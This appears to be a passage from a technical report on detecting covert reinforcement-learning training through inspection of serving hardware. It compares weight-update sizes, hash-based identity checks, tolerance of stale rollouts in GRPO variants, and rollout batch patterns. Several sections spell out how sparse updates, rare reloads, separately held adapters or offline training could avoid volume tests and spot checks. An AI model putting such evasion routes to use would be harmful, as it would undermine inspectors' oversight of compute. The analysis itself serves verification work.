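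The most detailed measurements come from Miahi and Belilovsky, who trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on competition mathematics for 400 steps, with four repetitions each. After every optimizer step, they compared the BF16 weights bit by bit with the previous version. About 99 percent were identical on average, and about 98 percent in the worst steps. The share was lowest around step 20, when the learning rate had just finished rising from zero to its full value. The main limits are that the models were small and answers were capped at 2,048 tokens. The tests also did not include agents that use tools over many rounds.

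*SparseRL-Sync* extends the result to larger models and more kinds of training. Hu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-weight model in five settings: three variants of the GRPO algorithm, an asynchronous system and an agent task. In all five, between 0.60 and 0.70 percent of values changed. They also tested models with 8, 106 and 671 billion weights, and at least 98 percent of values were unchanged from the first reload onward. In the 671-billion-weight model, the unchanged share reached 99.5 percent within a few steps.

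Newer studies report somewhat larger changes. Jiang and colleagues measured changes of 0.6 to 1.2 percent in six open models during the first five steps of training on software engineering tasks, and about 2 percent in two of those models during steps 6 to 15. *AReaL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a transfer system from the AReaL project, reports just under 2 percent on four sets of mathematics, coding and logic problems. *ROSE* gives only a loose bound.

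| Source | Weights in the models | What the researchers measured | BF16 values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 0.5–7 billion | 400 steps | about 1% |
| Hu and colleagues | 30 billion | five training settings | 0.60–0.70% |
| Hu and colleagues | 8–671 billion | successive reloads | 2% or less |
| Jiang and colleagues | six open models | steps 1–5 | 0.6–1.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 30 and 235 billion | steps 6–15 | about 2% |
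| Peng and colleagues | 8 and 30 billion | four sets of problems | under 2% |
| *ROSE* | 8 and 32 billion | step 10 | under 5% |

The changed values are scattered through the whole model. Software stores weights in blocks called tensors, and Hu and colleagues found that only 5 to 6 percent of tensors were unchanged after a reload. Even among the expert tensors, which process only some of the tokens, 98 percent changed at every one of ten consecutive reloads. Skipping unchanged tensors therefore saves little data, so a trainer has to send individual changed values with their positions.

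Reloading less often also reduces the total data moved, because many of the same values change repeatedly. Miahi and Belilovsky compared versions eight optimizer steps apart and found more than 98 percent of values identical. Eight separate updates of 1 percent each would carry 8 percent of the values in total, while one combined update would carry less than 2 percent. Reloading after every eighth step instead of after every step therefore cuts total traffic to about a quarter.

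### From changed values to bytes

In a sparse update, the trainer compares the new BF16 weights with the last ones it sent and lists the position and new value of every number that differs. The rollout worker writes the new values into those positions. PULSE, built by Miahi and Belilovsky, shortens the list of positions by recording the gaps between them. Positions 1,204, 1,310 and 1,395 become 1,204, 106 and 85. When 1 percent of values change, the average gap is about 100, which fits into one byte instead of four. An ordinary compression program then shrinks the result further.

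Positions explain why a 1 percent change doesn't automatically make a reload 100 times smaller. According to the cost formula in *SparseRL-Sync*, a changed value needs two bytes for the number and four for its position. If ρ is the share of changed values, the reduction is

2 / (6ρ) = 1 / (3ρ)

With ρ = 0.62 percent, the update is 54 times smaller than a full reload. Recording the gaps between positions cuts each position to two bytes, and compression cuts each value to about 1.2 bytes, so the reduction becomes 2 / (0.0062 × 3.2), or about 100 times. For models from 8 to 671 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used the formula to calculate reductions of 60 to 101 times, but did not measure them on a network. Their transfer experiments left out the extra compression. For the largest model, they projected a transfer of 31 gigabytes instead of 1,342, a reduction of 43 times.

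PULSE achieved greater compression in actual use. Miahi and Belilovsky give 140 megabytes as the typical update for a 7-billion-weight model, compared with 14 gigabytes for a full reload. In live training over the public internet, with a lower learning rate of 10^-6, updates averaged 108 megabytes, 130 times smaller than a full reload. The rollout workers rebuilt the trainer's BF16 weights exactly each time, and the models' scores on mathematics and programming rose by about 50 percentage points. In compression tests at the higher learning rate, updates were on average 79 times smaller.

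Peng and colleagues report a much smaller saving. Their updates for a 30-billion-weight model took up 2.5 to 2.9 gigabytes, about 16 times less than the 44.5 gigabytes of a full copy. They compressed the full copy too. Compared with the uncompressed model, at about 60 gigabytes, the updates were 21 to 24 times smaller. The share of changed values was also two to three times that in *SparseRL-Sync*, and AReaL-DTE stores positions as four-byte numbers before compression. For an 8-billion-weight model, the reduction was about 20 times.

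The other novelty in AReaL-DTE is that the trainer doesn't need to keep the old weights for comparison. Adam's running averages are still in memory after a step, so the software can calculate the step and subtract it again:

w_old = (w_new + η · m / (√v + ε)) / (1 − ηλ)

Here m and v include Adam's standard correction for early steps, and λ is the strength of weight decay, which many training runs use to shrink all weights slightly. The calculated old value can differ from the true one by a rounding error, but calculating it avoids keeping a full copy of the old weights in memory.

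Jiang and colleagues shrink the values themselves by sending a mask that marks which bits flipped. If a BF16 value changes from 0011111100000001 to 0011111100000010, the mask is 0000000000000011, where each 1 marks a flipped bit. Small changes rarely flip the leading bits, so the masks are mostly zeros and compress well. In tests on two models, this made updates 38 to 40 percent smaller than sending the new values. With the share of changed values set artificially high, at 3 and 5 percent, updates for the 247-gigabyte model came to 5.9 and 9.4 gigabytes, which is still 42 and 26 times smaller than a full reload.

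All of these systems still need a full copy of the weights at the start. A rollout worker that restarts or misses an update may need another full copy, because each update can be applied only to the version before it. PULSE publishes a full copy after every 50 updates for this purpose.

### Lower precision

Coarser number formats round away more of the changes. Hu and colleagues compared three formats in one training run with the 30-billion-weight model. They found that 2.43 percent of values changed in FP16, which has ten fraction bits, 0.61 percent in BF16, and 0.066 percent in FP8. Miahi and Belilovsky had projected about 0.3 percent for FP8 from the spacing of its values, which is several times the measured share.

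An FP8 update could therefore be roughly 300 times smaller than a full FP8 reload, before any compression. For 30 billion weights, 0.066 percent is about 20 million values. With one byte for each value and four for its position, they would take about 100 megabytes, compared with 30 gigabytes for the full reload.

This figure comes from one model and one training run. Many 8-bit models also store scale factors, numbers by which the software multiplies a whole group of weights. Jiang and colleagues point out that a change in one scale factor can alter many converted values, and they have not yet tested their system with FP8 rollouts. The actual reduction will depend on how often the operator recalculates the scale factors.

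### Adapters

An operator can also train a small addition to the model instead of the model itself. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weights stay fixed and training changes only an adapter, which consists of pairs of narrow matrices. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the model computes with

W + BA

where B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The full matrix has 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, the adapter has only 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many, and takes up 262 kilobytes in BF16 instead of 34 megabytes.

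Nearly every adapter weight changes at each step, so there is no point in sending the positions of the changed weights. *SparseRL-Sync* therefore sends adapters whole and uses sparse updates for other weights. An adapter with rank r = 16 on every large matrix would need about as much traffic as a good sparse update of the full model, and one with r = 1 would need a sixteenth as much. However, an adapter restricts what the model can learn, since each matrix can change only in r independent directions.

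### Volume tests and identity tests

A volume test raises an alarm when more data enters an allocation than serving should need. Full reloads would easily trigger it. AReaL's 32-billion-weight run, at 64 gigabytes every 31 minutes, would average 34 megabytes per second, far above the limit of 1 megabyte per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed. Updates 100 times smaller would average 0.34 megabytes per second, which is below that limit. Such rates are realistic, since the live PULSE deployment averages 0.3 megabytes per second for each copy, with about one 108-megabyte update every six minutes.

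Updates to very large models remain easier to detect. Jiang and colleagues cite a report in which the average update to a 1,024-gibibyte checkpoint was 1.98 percent of its size, or about 22 gigabytes. One such update every 5 to 10 minutes averages 36 to 73 megabytes per second. But a model that large would probably run on a large allocation, where user traffic is also heavier.

Lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 would not make the test work again, because a serving machine also has to load its model when it starts. Loading a model with 7 billion weights moves as much data as 100 sparse updates. If each of the 236 daily reloads in AReaL's 7-billion-weight run moved 140 megabytes, the total would be 33 gigabytes, less than the data moved by three restarts. An inspector who knew only the daily total could not tell a day of training from a few restarts, although the timing of the transfers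 might differ.

An identity test checks whether the weights are the same as before, so the size of the update doesn't matter. It can use a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing even one bit will almost certainly change the fingerprint, and one optimizer step on the 30-billion-weight model in *SparseRL-Sync* changed about 180 million values in BF16 and about 20 million in FP8. An operator couldn't avoid the test by making updates even smaller, because a step that changes no rounded value leaves the rollout model exactly as it was. AReaL-DTE doesn't publish a new version in that case.

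Training systems already use this test to catch transmission errors. PULSE attaches a SHA-256 hash of the complete new model to every update, and each rollout worker checks its own copy against that hash. Miahi and Belilovsky report that the check takes 0.8 seconds for 14 gigabytes of weights. An inspector could run the same calculation, but would need access to the weights or a trusted device inside the machine, whereas a volume test needs only a meter on the cable.

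The hash has to cover the weights in use on the chips, because NeMo-DCR and AReaL-DTE both write updates directly into the live model, and the file on disk that the server loaded at startup can stay the same throughout training. The inspector also needs a fixed order for the data, because serving programs merge, split and rearrange tensors to suit their hardware. Without a fixed order, the same model on two kinds of server could produce different hashes. PULSE calculates its hash in a fixed order, and NeMo-DCR describes every change in the standard layout that the model-sharing company Hugging Face uses for published models.

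Because changes are spread so widely, a partial check would usually detect a full-model update. In *SparseRL-Sync*, the hash of one randomly chosen tensor would differ after about 94 percent of reloads. If 0.6 percent of values change, comparing 1,000 randomly chosen values has a 99.8 percent chance of finding a difference. For the FP8 result, the chance would be only about 48 percent with 1,000 values, but 99.9 percent with 10,000.

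Such spot checks can miss an adapter if the inspector samples only the original model. Serving software can keep the adapter separate and add its effect during the calculation, so a hash of the original weights would match after every reload even if the model's behaviour had changed. An identity test therefore has to include every adapter loaded on the machine.

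## How old can the rollout weights be before training fails?

With ordinary GRPO, training can collapse when the rollout weights are only a few optimizer steps behind the trainer. Newer methods have worked with lags of hundreds of steps, and in one case about a thousand, so a whole run may need fewer than five reloads. Training on one fixed set of rollouts needs no reloads. These results come from models with at most 32 billion weights, mostly in short runs on mathematics. A study that used far more computing power settled on a maximum lag of eight steps.

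### Why old rollouts destabilize training

The importance ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small changes multiply. If each token of a 5,000-token answer has become 0.1 percent more probable, the whole answer has become about 148 times as probable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few such answers can dominate an update. They measure the problem with the effective sample size,

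ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

where w_i is the ratio for rollout i. Four rollouts with a ratio of 1 each have an effective sample size of 4. If one of them has a ratio of 8 and the others have 0.5, the effective size falls to 1.4, and the trainer is learning from little more than one answer.

In their main example, Huang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on competition mathematics, using rollouts up to ten steps old. The effective sample size shrank first. The trainer's policy then moved rapidly away from the rollout policy, and reward and accuracy dropped. They had capped the ratio at 8, which delayed collapse longer than any other clipping or masking rule they tried but did not prevent it. On longer tasks, training failed at smaller lags. When the model could call tools up to five times and write up to 12,000 tokens, the same kind of correction failed at a lag of two steps.

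Many trainers avoid these huge products by weighting each token only by its own ratio, but this makes the gradient slightly wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, prove that the error is at most

|A| · (e^D − 1) · Σ_t ‖s_t‖

where A is the advantage, s_t is the gradient of token t's log probability, and D is the sum of |log r| over all the tokens, with r the token's ratio. Doubling the length of an answer at the same drift per token might raise D from 1 to 2, and e^D − 1 would then rise from 1.7 to 6.4. This is only an upper limit, and the actual error can be much smaller. Experiments with plain GRPO in *BAPO* (2025) show the practical symptoms: with older rollouts, the trainer clips more tokens, the model's answers lose variety faster and training becomes less stable.

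### A stability limit for plain GRPO

How much two versions of a model differ depends on the learning rate as well as the number of steps between them, because a higher learning rate moves the weights further in each step. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore varied both the reload interval S and the learning rate η in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights on 7,500 competition problems, using 256 problems per optimizer step and eight answers to each. Their only correction for old rollouts was GRPO's usual clipping.

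The table shows the optimizer step at which the average reward suddenly dropped. Both models gave the same results.

| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10^-7 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10^-7 | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10^-7 | stable | stable | 320 |

Every run stayed stable when the product of the reload interval S and the learning rate η was 1.6 × 10^-6 or less, and every run collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10^-6 or more. Doubling the reload interval therefore required halving the learning rate to keep the product the same. Longer runs with the 3-billion-weight model narrowed the gap between these two values. At S = 32 and η = 8 × 10^-8 (a product of 2.56 × 10^-6), training remained stable for about 1,400 steps.

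Within the unstable region, the reload interval had no visible effect on when training collapsed. The step of collapse multiplied by the learning rate is always 3.2 × 10^-5, so Song and colleagues describe a "collapse clock" that measures the total learning rate summed over steps. In their account, old rollouts bias the updates, which can push the model further in the direction it is already moving and increase the bias of the next updates in that direction. Adam limits the size of each step, so once the drift is steady, the model moves roughly the same distance per unit of learning rate until the old rollouts are no longer useful for guiding updates.

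A test on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, gave similar results, but training took longer to collapse. At a reload interval of S = 16, it collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 steps at the three higher learning rates, in each case when the learning rate summed over all steps reached 6.4 × 10^-5. At a learning rate of 10^-7, training stayed stable for about 800 steps. The boundary between stability and collapse again lay where the product of reload interval and learning rate was between 1.6 × 10^-6 and 3.2 × 10^-6, but the test used only one reload interval, so it couldn't show whether stability depends on the product.

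A lower learning rate can only delay a collapse in some cases, and some runs improved before they failed. *GAC* had linked collapse to the alignment of consecutive gradients, but this alignment gave little warning near the boundary. It fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only shortly before the reward dropped.

The collapse dates in the table are less precise than they look. Song and colleagues dated each collapse by the first reloaded version that performed badly, so every date is a multiple of S. At S = 32 and the highest learning rate, the model had already failed by the first reload. Most settings were run only once, but three repetitions of the larger Llama model at S = 32 all collapsed at the same reloads.

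Other experiments suggest that the limit varies widely between set-ups. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics at a learning rate of 2 × 10^-6 and reloaded the rollout weights every 64 steps. The product of learning rate and reload interval was therefore 1.28 × 10^-4, 80 times the largest stable value in the main Llama tests. Uncorrected GRPO still reached 74 to 78 percent accuracy after 100 steps. With a reload after 96 steps, its final accuracy was 10 to 28 percent. The model's answers were at most 512 tokens long, compared with 4,096 in the Llama runs, which may explain part of the difference.

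Pan also found that the clipping rule in these runs had never taken effect. The training framework, verl, can calculate the importance ratio using probabilities the trainer recomputes just before the update, instead of those the rollout worker recorded. With one optimizer step per batch, both probabilities in the ratio come from the same weights, so the ratio is always 1. Song and colleagues also used verl with one step per batch. They define the ratio against the rollout policy, but if their software used the recomputed probabilities, their limit applies to GRPO without working clipping.

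### How many reloads the limit implies

A run of T optimizer steps with a reload every S steps needs T/S reloads. Multiplying the top and bottom by the learning rate gives

reloads = Tη / (Sη) = total learning rate / (S · η)

If stability requires S · η to stay below a limit c, the run needs at least Tη/c reloads. For 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10^-6, Tη is 10^-3, so with c = 1.6 × 10^-6 the minimum is 625 reloads.

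If the operator reloads only every 16 steps, the learning rate has to drop to 10^-7 to stay within the limit, and reaching the same total takes 10,000 steps. That requires 625 reloads, so the operator generates ten times as many rollouts without saving any reloads.

The number of reloads per day does fall, however. If each step takes ten minutes, the original run lasts about seven days and needs 90 reloads a day. The slower run lasts 69 days and needs nine a day, just under the threshold of ten. An inspector would notice the slower run more easily by counting reloads over several months than by looking at each day separately.

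This calculation is inferred from small models and is rough even for them. At a learning rate of 10^-6, the limit corresponds to an interval of 1.6 steps, but a real interval must be a whole number of steps. Song and colleagues' theory uses the average lag, (S − 1)/2, which differs noticeably from S/2 when intervals are short. In their tests, the average lag times the learning rate was at most 1.24 × 10^-6 in stable runs and at least 1.5 × 10^-6 in runs that collapsed. By that measure, reloading every three steps at this learning rate would be safe, and 1,000 steps would need about 333 reloads.

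The total learning rate is also an imperfect measure of how much a model learns. The stable Qwen3-8B run raised accuracy on mathematics benchmarks to about 67 percent with a total of only 8 × 10^-5 and about 50 reloads. An operator can use the formula to compare schedules with the same total, but not to work out what total they need.

### Methods that tolerate older rollouts

To waste fewer tokens than ordinary clipping does, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, developed a method called M2PO that removes only the most extreme ones. Ma (2025), in *Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization (M2PO)*, gives its measure of how far a batch has drifted:

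M = (1/N) · Σ (log r_i)²

where r_i is the importance ratio of token i and N is the number of tokens. The trainer drops outlying tokens until M falls below a threshold. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, used the recommended threshold of 0.04 in their tests of the method. Take five tokens with ratios of 1.3, 1.1, 1.0, 0.95 and 50. The average is about 3.1, almost entirely because of the last token. Without that token it is 0.02, so the other four stay in the update. Ordinary clipping with a range of 0.8 to 1.2 would remove the first token's contribution as well if it came from a correct answer.

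According to the project page for *Prosperity before Collapse*, M2PO remained stable with rollouts at least 256 model updates old. It matched training on fresh rollouts across six models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The 32-billion-weight model is the largest in these tests of methods that correct for old rollouts.

Huang and colleagues keep the old rollouts but take smaller steps when a few of them account for most of the total weight. Their method, variance controlled policy optimization (VCPO), multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the effective sample size relative to that of fresh rollouts. If the effective sample size drops to a quarter of its value for fresh rollouts, the learning rate halves. VCPO also changes the baseline that the trainer subtracts from the rewards, so that answers with large ratios and large gradients add less noise. With VCPO, a model with 7 billion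 parameters trained stably at lags of up to 128 steps and performed as well as with synchronous training.

The same experiments suggest that most operators have no reason to go that far, because with separate chips for training and rollouts, the speed gain had already levelled off at a lag of ten steps. Huang and colleagues permitted a lag of up to 128 steps but updated the workers during generation, so they showed how much lag training can tolerate but didn't test reloading the weights only every 128 steps.

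Truncated importance sampling, a simpler correction, may also be enough for short runs. It weights each token by its importance ratio but caps the weight, at 2 in Pan's tests. With a reload after 96 steps, it ended at 76 to 79 percent accuracy in the same setting where uncorrected GRPO had fallen below 30 percent. But these runs lasted only 100 steps, so nearly all the rollouts came from the original model.

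### Four rounds of rollouts in 4,096 steps

Of the methods that still refresh the rollouts, Mu-GRPO, by Tian and colleagues, reduces reloads the most. It splits training into a few large stages. In each stage, the current model generates a large set of answers, and the system records the probability of every token. The trainer then takes 1,024 optimizer steps on this fixed set before the next stage begins.

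The first runs used ordinary GRPO on the same schedule. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the trainer discarded more and more tokens, and accuracy levelled off too low. With a much wider range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first but collapsed midway through training.

The collapse came from answers with negative advantages, which training makes less probable. If the current model would almost never write the 200th token of an incorrect answer, the tokens after it may still have ratios close to 1, because each ratio only compares the old and current models' probabilities for one token given the text before it. Training therefore continues on the rest of an answer that the current model would hardly ever reach. Removing the text after the improbable tokens prevented the collapse, but removing only those tokens did not.

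Mu-GRPO leaves an entire answer out of the update if the answer has a negative advantage and any of its tokens has a ratio below a threshold such as 10^-4. The other answers keep the wide clipping range, so the trainer can still learn from old rollouts.

The main test compared four methods on five models, each trained for 4,096 steps. The numbers are average scores in percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

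| Model | GRPO, new rollouts every 4 steps | GRPO, every 1,024 steps | M2PO, every 1,024 steps | Mu-GRPO, every 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 50.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 67.8 | 68.6 |

Mu-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models. M2PO was never more than 1.5 points behind standard GRPO, even at four times the lag its developers had reported. Plain GRPO lost between 4 and 9 points at the long interval. It did not show the sudden failure that Song and colleagues observed, although any learning rate above about 3 × 10^-9 would put this schedule beyond their limit.

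Standard GRPO needed 1,024 weight transfers for these runs and Mu-GRPO needed four. The first stage uses the original model, so an inspector would see only three new versions after the initial load. The Mu-GRPO run took 18.1 hours on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, or about five transfers a day, and 51.3 hours on DeepSeek-7B, or about two a day. More chips would shorten the run and raise the daily rate, but the total would still be four.

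Mu-GRPO's infrequent weight updates also saved time, unlike the extra lag in Huang and colleagues' tests. The same chips alternated between generating and training, and switching less often left more memory for generation. This shortened training by a factor of 1.53 on average. In a coding test, Mu-GRPO reached 38.6 percent accuracy in 45.7 hours, compared with 39.3 percent in 98.9 hours for standard GRPO. An operator could therefore reload weights rarely to save money, without intending to hide the training.

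Tian and colleagues also varied the number of stages while keeping the total at 4,096 steps. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, eight stages scored 47.3 percent, four scored 48.0, two scored 46.1 and one scored 45.7. The one-stage run, whose rollouts all came from the original model, was only 2.3 points below the best result. However, each reported score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test benchmarks, so the scores would not show any decline later in the run.

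### A loss without importance weights

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, replace the usual update rule with one that works directly on old rollouts. Their method is called OAPL. It starts from a compromise between a high reward and staying close to the rollout policy π_old:

maximize E[r] − β · KL(π, π_old)

where r is the reward, KL measures the difference between the two policies, and β sets the price of moving away. This problem has a known solution π*, which satisfies

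β · log(π*(y) / π_old(y)) = r(y) − V

for every answer y. V is a baseline that the trainer estimates from a group of G answers as β · log((1/G) · Σ exp(r_i/β)). OAPL trains the model to make the two sides equal by minimizing the squared difference between them, as in ordinary regression.

In the earlier example, one of the four answers to "What is 27 × 14?" earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. With β = 1, V is log((e + 3)/4) = 0.357, so the right side is 0.643 for the correct answer and −0.357 for each wrong one. The correct answer should therefore become e^0.643 = 1.9 times as probable, and each wrong one 0.7 times as probable. If the rollout policy was right 25 percent of the time, the new policy should be right about 48 percent of the time.

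The ratio of the two policies still appears in this equation, but as the quantity the model learns to match. It doesn't multiply the gradient as an importance weight, so a few extreme ratios can't dominate the update in the same way. The correct solution is also the same when the answers come from an old policy. In practice, Ritter and colleagues use a much smaller β on the left side than in V, which allows far larger changes than in this example.

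The mathematics experiments with OAPL used a model with 4 billion parameters and a learning rate of 10^-6, and reloaded the rollout weights every 50 steps. OAPL scored higher on three sets of competition problems than GRPO with importance sampling and a lag of at most one step. It also learned stably with a reload every 100 steps. The product S · η was 5 × 10^-5 in the main runs and 10^-4 in the runs with 100-step reloads, about 30 and 60 times the limit for plain GRPO in the Llama tests.

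The coding experiment used even fewer reloads. Ritter and colleagues started from the same 14-billion-weight model as DeepCoder, a public coding model trained with a version of GRPO. They generated eight answers to each of DeepCoder's training problems, removed the problems the model never solved, and trained on the rest for about 400 steps. They then loaded the new weights, generated answers to 4,000 problems, and trained on those answers for four passes. They describe this as equivalent to two rounds with a reload interval of about 400 steps, so the rollout workers needed only one new version of the model.

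OAPL matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder on a benchmark of 279 coding problems, using about 200,000 rollouts compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. The difference in compute is somewhat smaller, because many of DeepCoder's rollouts had a lower length limit. Counting each of those as half a rollout reduces its total to about 580,000.

The comparison is less favourable to OAPL than it first appears, because Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6 percent and compared their model with the lower score they measured. They also reported the best of four checkpoints from the second round. Still, the experiment shows that a single reload can be enough to improve coding ability substantially.

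### Training on one fixed set of rollouts

Offline reinforcement learning removes the need to reload weights. The original model generates all the answers in advance, and the trainer works only with the stored answers and their scores. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* on a 32-billion-weight model that earlier training had made strong at mathematics.

They collected 6,068 difficult problems and generated eight answers to each. After removing problems with all correct or all wrong answers, as well as very long correct answers, they had 30,215 rollouts. Training took 800 steps with 128 rollouts per step, so the trainer used each rollout about 3.4 times. The loss is simple:

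L = −Σ R_i · π(y_i)

where R_i is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and π(y_i) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Minimizing it makes correct answers more probable and wrong answers less so. Lu and colleagues did not use importance sampling.

The model's score rose from 85.7 to 90.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and from 84.2 to 85.6 percent on the 2025 AIME. The second gain is less than half a problem, so it provides little evidence on its own. There was no run with repeated reloads under the same conditions to show how much performance was lost by using the fixed set.

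Lu and colleagues acknowledge that offline training depends on the quality of the original answers. A model can't try out a newly learned strategy and build on it, so they recommend the method mainly for improving models that are already good. In Tian and colleagues' tests, a single stage gave a lower result than four stages, which fits this view.

If the trainer is elsewhere, an inspector of the rollout machines will find no weight updates during offline training, because those machines run one fixed model throughout and send out only the finished rollouts. An operator could also repeat the process every few weeks with an improved model, and each reload would look like an ordinary version change.

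### Do the results hold for larger models?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, provide the best evidence from long runs. They trained a model with 8 billion weights for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours. A second run used 50,000 GPU-hours to train a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only part of the network. They tested different maximum lags, found that eight steps worked best, and used that limit in their final method.

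That number is also a limit on age. Their trainer waits if it gets eight steps ahead, but it sends new weights to the rollout workers after every update, so the system still performs about 1,000 reloads per 1,000 steps. They also tested a simpler schedule that takes eight steps on each large batch of rollouts and would need only 125 reloads. It came close to the same final score but needed more computing power to get there.

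Khatri and colleagues did not test M2PO, Mu-GRPO or OAPL, so none of this shows that longer lags fail at scale. But in their experiments, some methods that looked better with little compute fell behind with more, and the choice of loss changed the score at which progress levelled off. The longest Mu-GRPO run used about 205 GPU-hours, several hundred times less than their largest run. A method that keeps up with standard GRPO in the smaller run could still level off at a lower score in the larger one.

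Architecture and task may also matter. Huang and colleagues tested only models that use all their weights for every token, and they warn that mixture-of-experts models could magnify the difference between trainer and rollout worker. Their long tool-use runs had a lag of only two steps. M2PO, Mu-GRPO and OAPL have so far been shown to work mainly on mathematics and coding problems with answers that a program can check. Agents that work for hours produce longer rollouts, so small changes in probability can accumulate over more tokens.

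A method can also lose its advantage in a different kind of training. *AsyncOPD* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2026) studied distillation, in which a student model generates answers and a stronger teacher scores each token. The harm from old rollouts depended on the loss function, and M2PO brought no consistent improvement over a simpler correction.

Set-up errors can also distort comparisons between methods. Pan first found that a new method clearly beat truncated importance sampling, then discovered four hidden problems in the set-up. One made a trainer use the same batch for its first 33 updates. After Pan corrected the problems, the two methods performed equally well in one of the two training systems, and the new method had a smaller lead in the other. Similar errors could affect other studies that report large gains over GRPO.

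There is no public test of lags in the hundreds on a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Little can be inferred about the longest workable interval from Composer 2's frequent reloads, since Cursor had no reason to hide them. For models with up to about 32 billion weights, an inspector can't treat the absence of frequent reloads as evidence that no training is happening. For frontier models, infrequent reloads might reduce performance, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

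The table converts each schedule into reloads per 1,000 optimizer steps. The figures for M2PO and VCPO are for an operator who reloads only as often as the tested lag requires. The range for plain GRPO is the extrapolation from small models at a learning rate of 10^-6. The amount of data per step varies by study. Song and colleagues used 256 problems, for example, while Tian and colleagues used 32.

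| Method | Source | Largest model | Reload interval in steps | Reloads per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous updates, lag of at most 8 | Khatri and colleagues | Llama 4 mixture-of-experts | 1 | 1,000 |
| Plain GRPO, extrapolated limit | Song and colleagues | 8 billion | 1.6–3 | 333–625 |
| Standard GRPO | Tian and colleagues | 8 billion | 4 | 250 |
| Eight steps per large batch | Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion | 8 | 125 |
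| OAPL, mathematics | Ritter and colleagues | 4 billion | 50 or 100 | 20 or 10 |
| Truncated importance sampling | Pan | 1.5 billion | 96 | about 10 |
| VCPO | Huang and colleagues | 7 billion | 128 | about 8 |
| M2PO | Zheng and colleagues | 32 billion | 256 | about 4 |
| OAPL, coding | Ritter and colleagues | 14 billion | about 400 | 2–3 |
| Mu-GRPO | Tian and colleagues | 8 billion | 1,024 | about 1 |
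| Offline training | Lu and colleagues | 32 billion | none | 0 |

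## Do rollout batches look different from user traffic?

Rollouts for long reasoning tasks look quite different from typical user traffic. Many requests share one prompt, the answers run to thousands of tokens, and the machines stay busy day and night. Rollouts for coding agents, however, closely resemble ordinary coding-agent traffic, and model evaluations and bulk data jobs share most of the remaining features of rollouts. Newer training methods also remove some of these patterns. Repeated prompts are probably the most useful feature for an inspector, because the training methods that need the fewest weight reloads have so far relied on repeated prompts.

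### How a serving engine forms batches

A serving engine is the program that runs a model on a group of chips and decides which requests to process together. It handles each request in two phases. During prefill, it can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because it already has them. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) found that the length of the prompt mainly determines how long a user waits for the first token, while the length of the answer determines how long the whole request takes.

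Decoding a single answer leaves most of a chip idle, so engines decode many together using continuous batching. In each round, the engine adds one token to every active answer. When an answer ends, a waiting request can take its place in the next round. In *TAILROLL*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that each answer in a batch of 256 grew half as fast as an answer decoded alone, so the full batch produced about 128 times as many tokens per second.

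The batch shape is the pattern of work on the chips. It covers the number of sequences in progress, the lengths of prompts and answers, the arrival times of requests, and the prefixes (opening stretches of text) that requests share. Shared prefixes reduce the work because the engine can keep their KV cache and skip that part of the prefill. An inspector could know the batch shape without knowing what any of the text was about.

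### Features of rollouts and their causes

Rollout requests come in groups because GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025), which describes a rollout system from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, gives 8 to 16 answers per prompt as typical and mentions experiments with 512 or more. For Moonshot's Kimi K2, a model of about a terabyte, each training step had 6,400 requests but only 800 different prompts. Answers to the same prompt also tended to have similar lengths.

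Rollouts for reasoning tasks are long because the model writes out its intermediate steps, and the hardest problems take many more steps than average. Zhang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, recorded 88 training steps in production. In a representative step, the longest tenth of answers contained 34 percent of all tokens. *CTRL* (2026) and *RollPacker* (2025), two other papers on faster rollouts, also report highly uneven lengths. Hong, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Mixed RL Rollouts Beyond Prefix Locality*, measured three kinds of rollouts that shared one pool of machines at the Chinese company StepFun.

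| Source | Kind of rollout | Typical answer in tokens | Long answers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | mathematics, Kimi K2 | mean 38,959 | – | 98,304 |
| Qin and colleagues | images and text | mean 7,615 | – | 40,960 |
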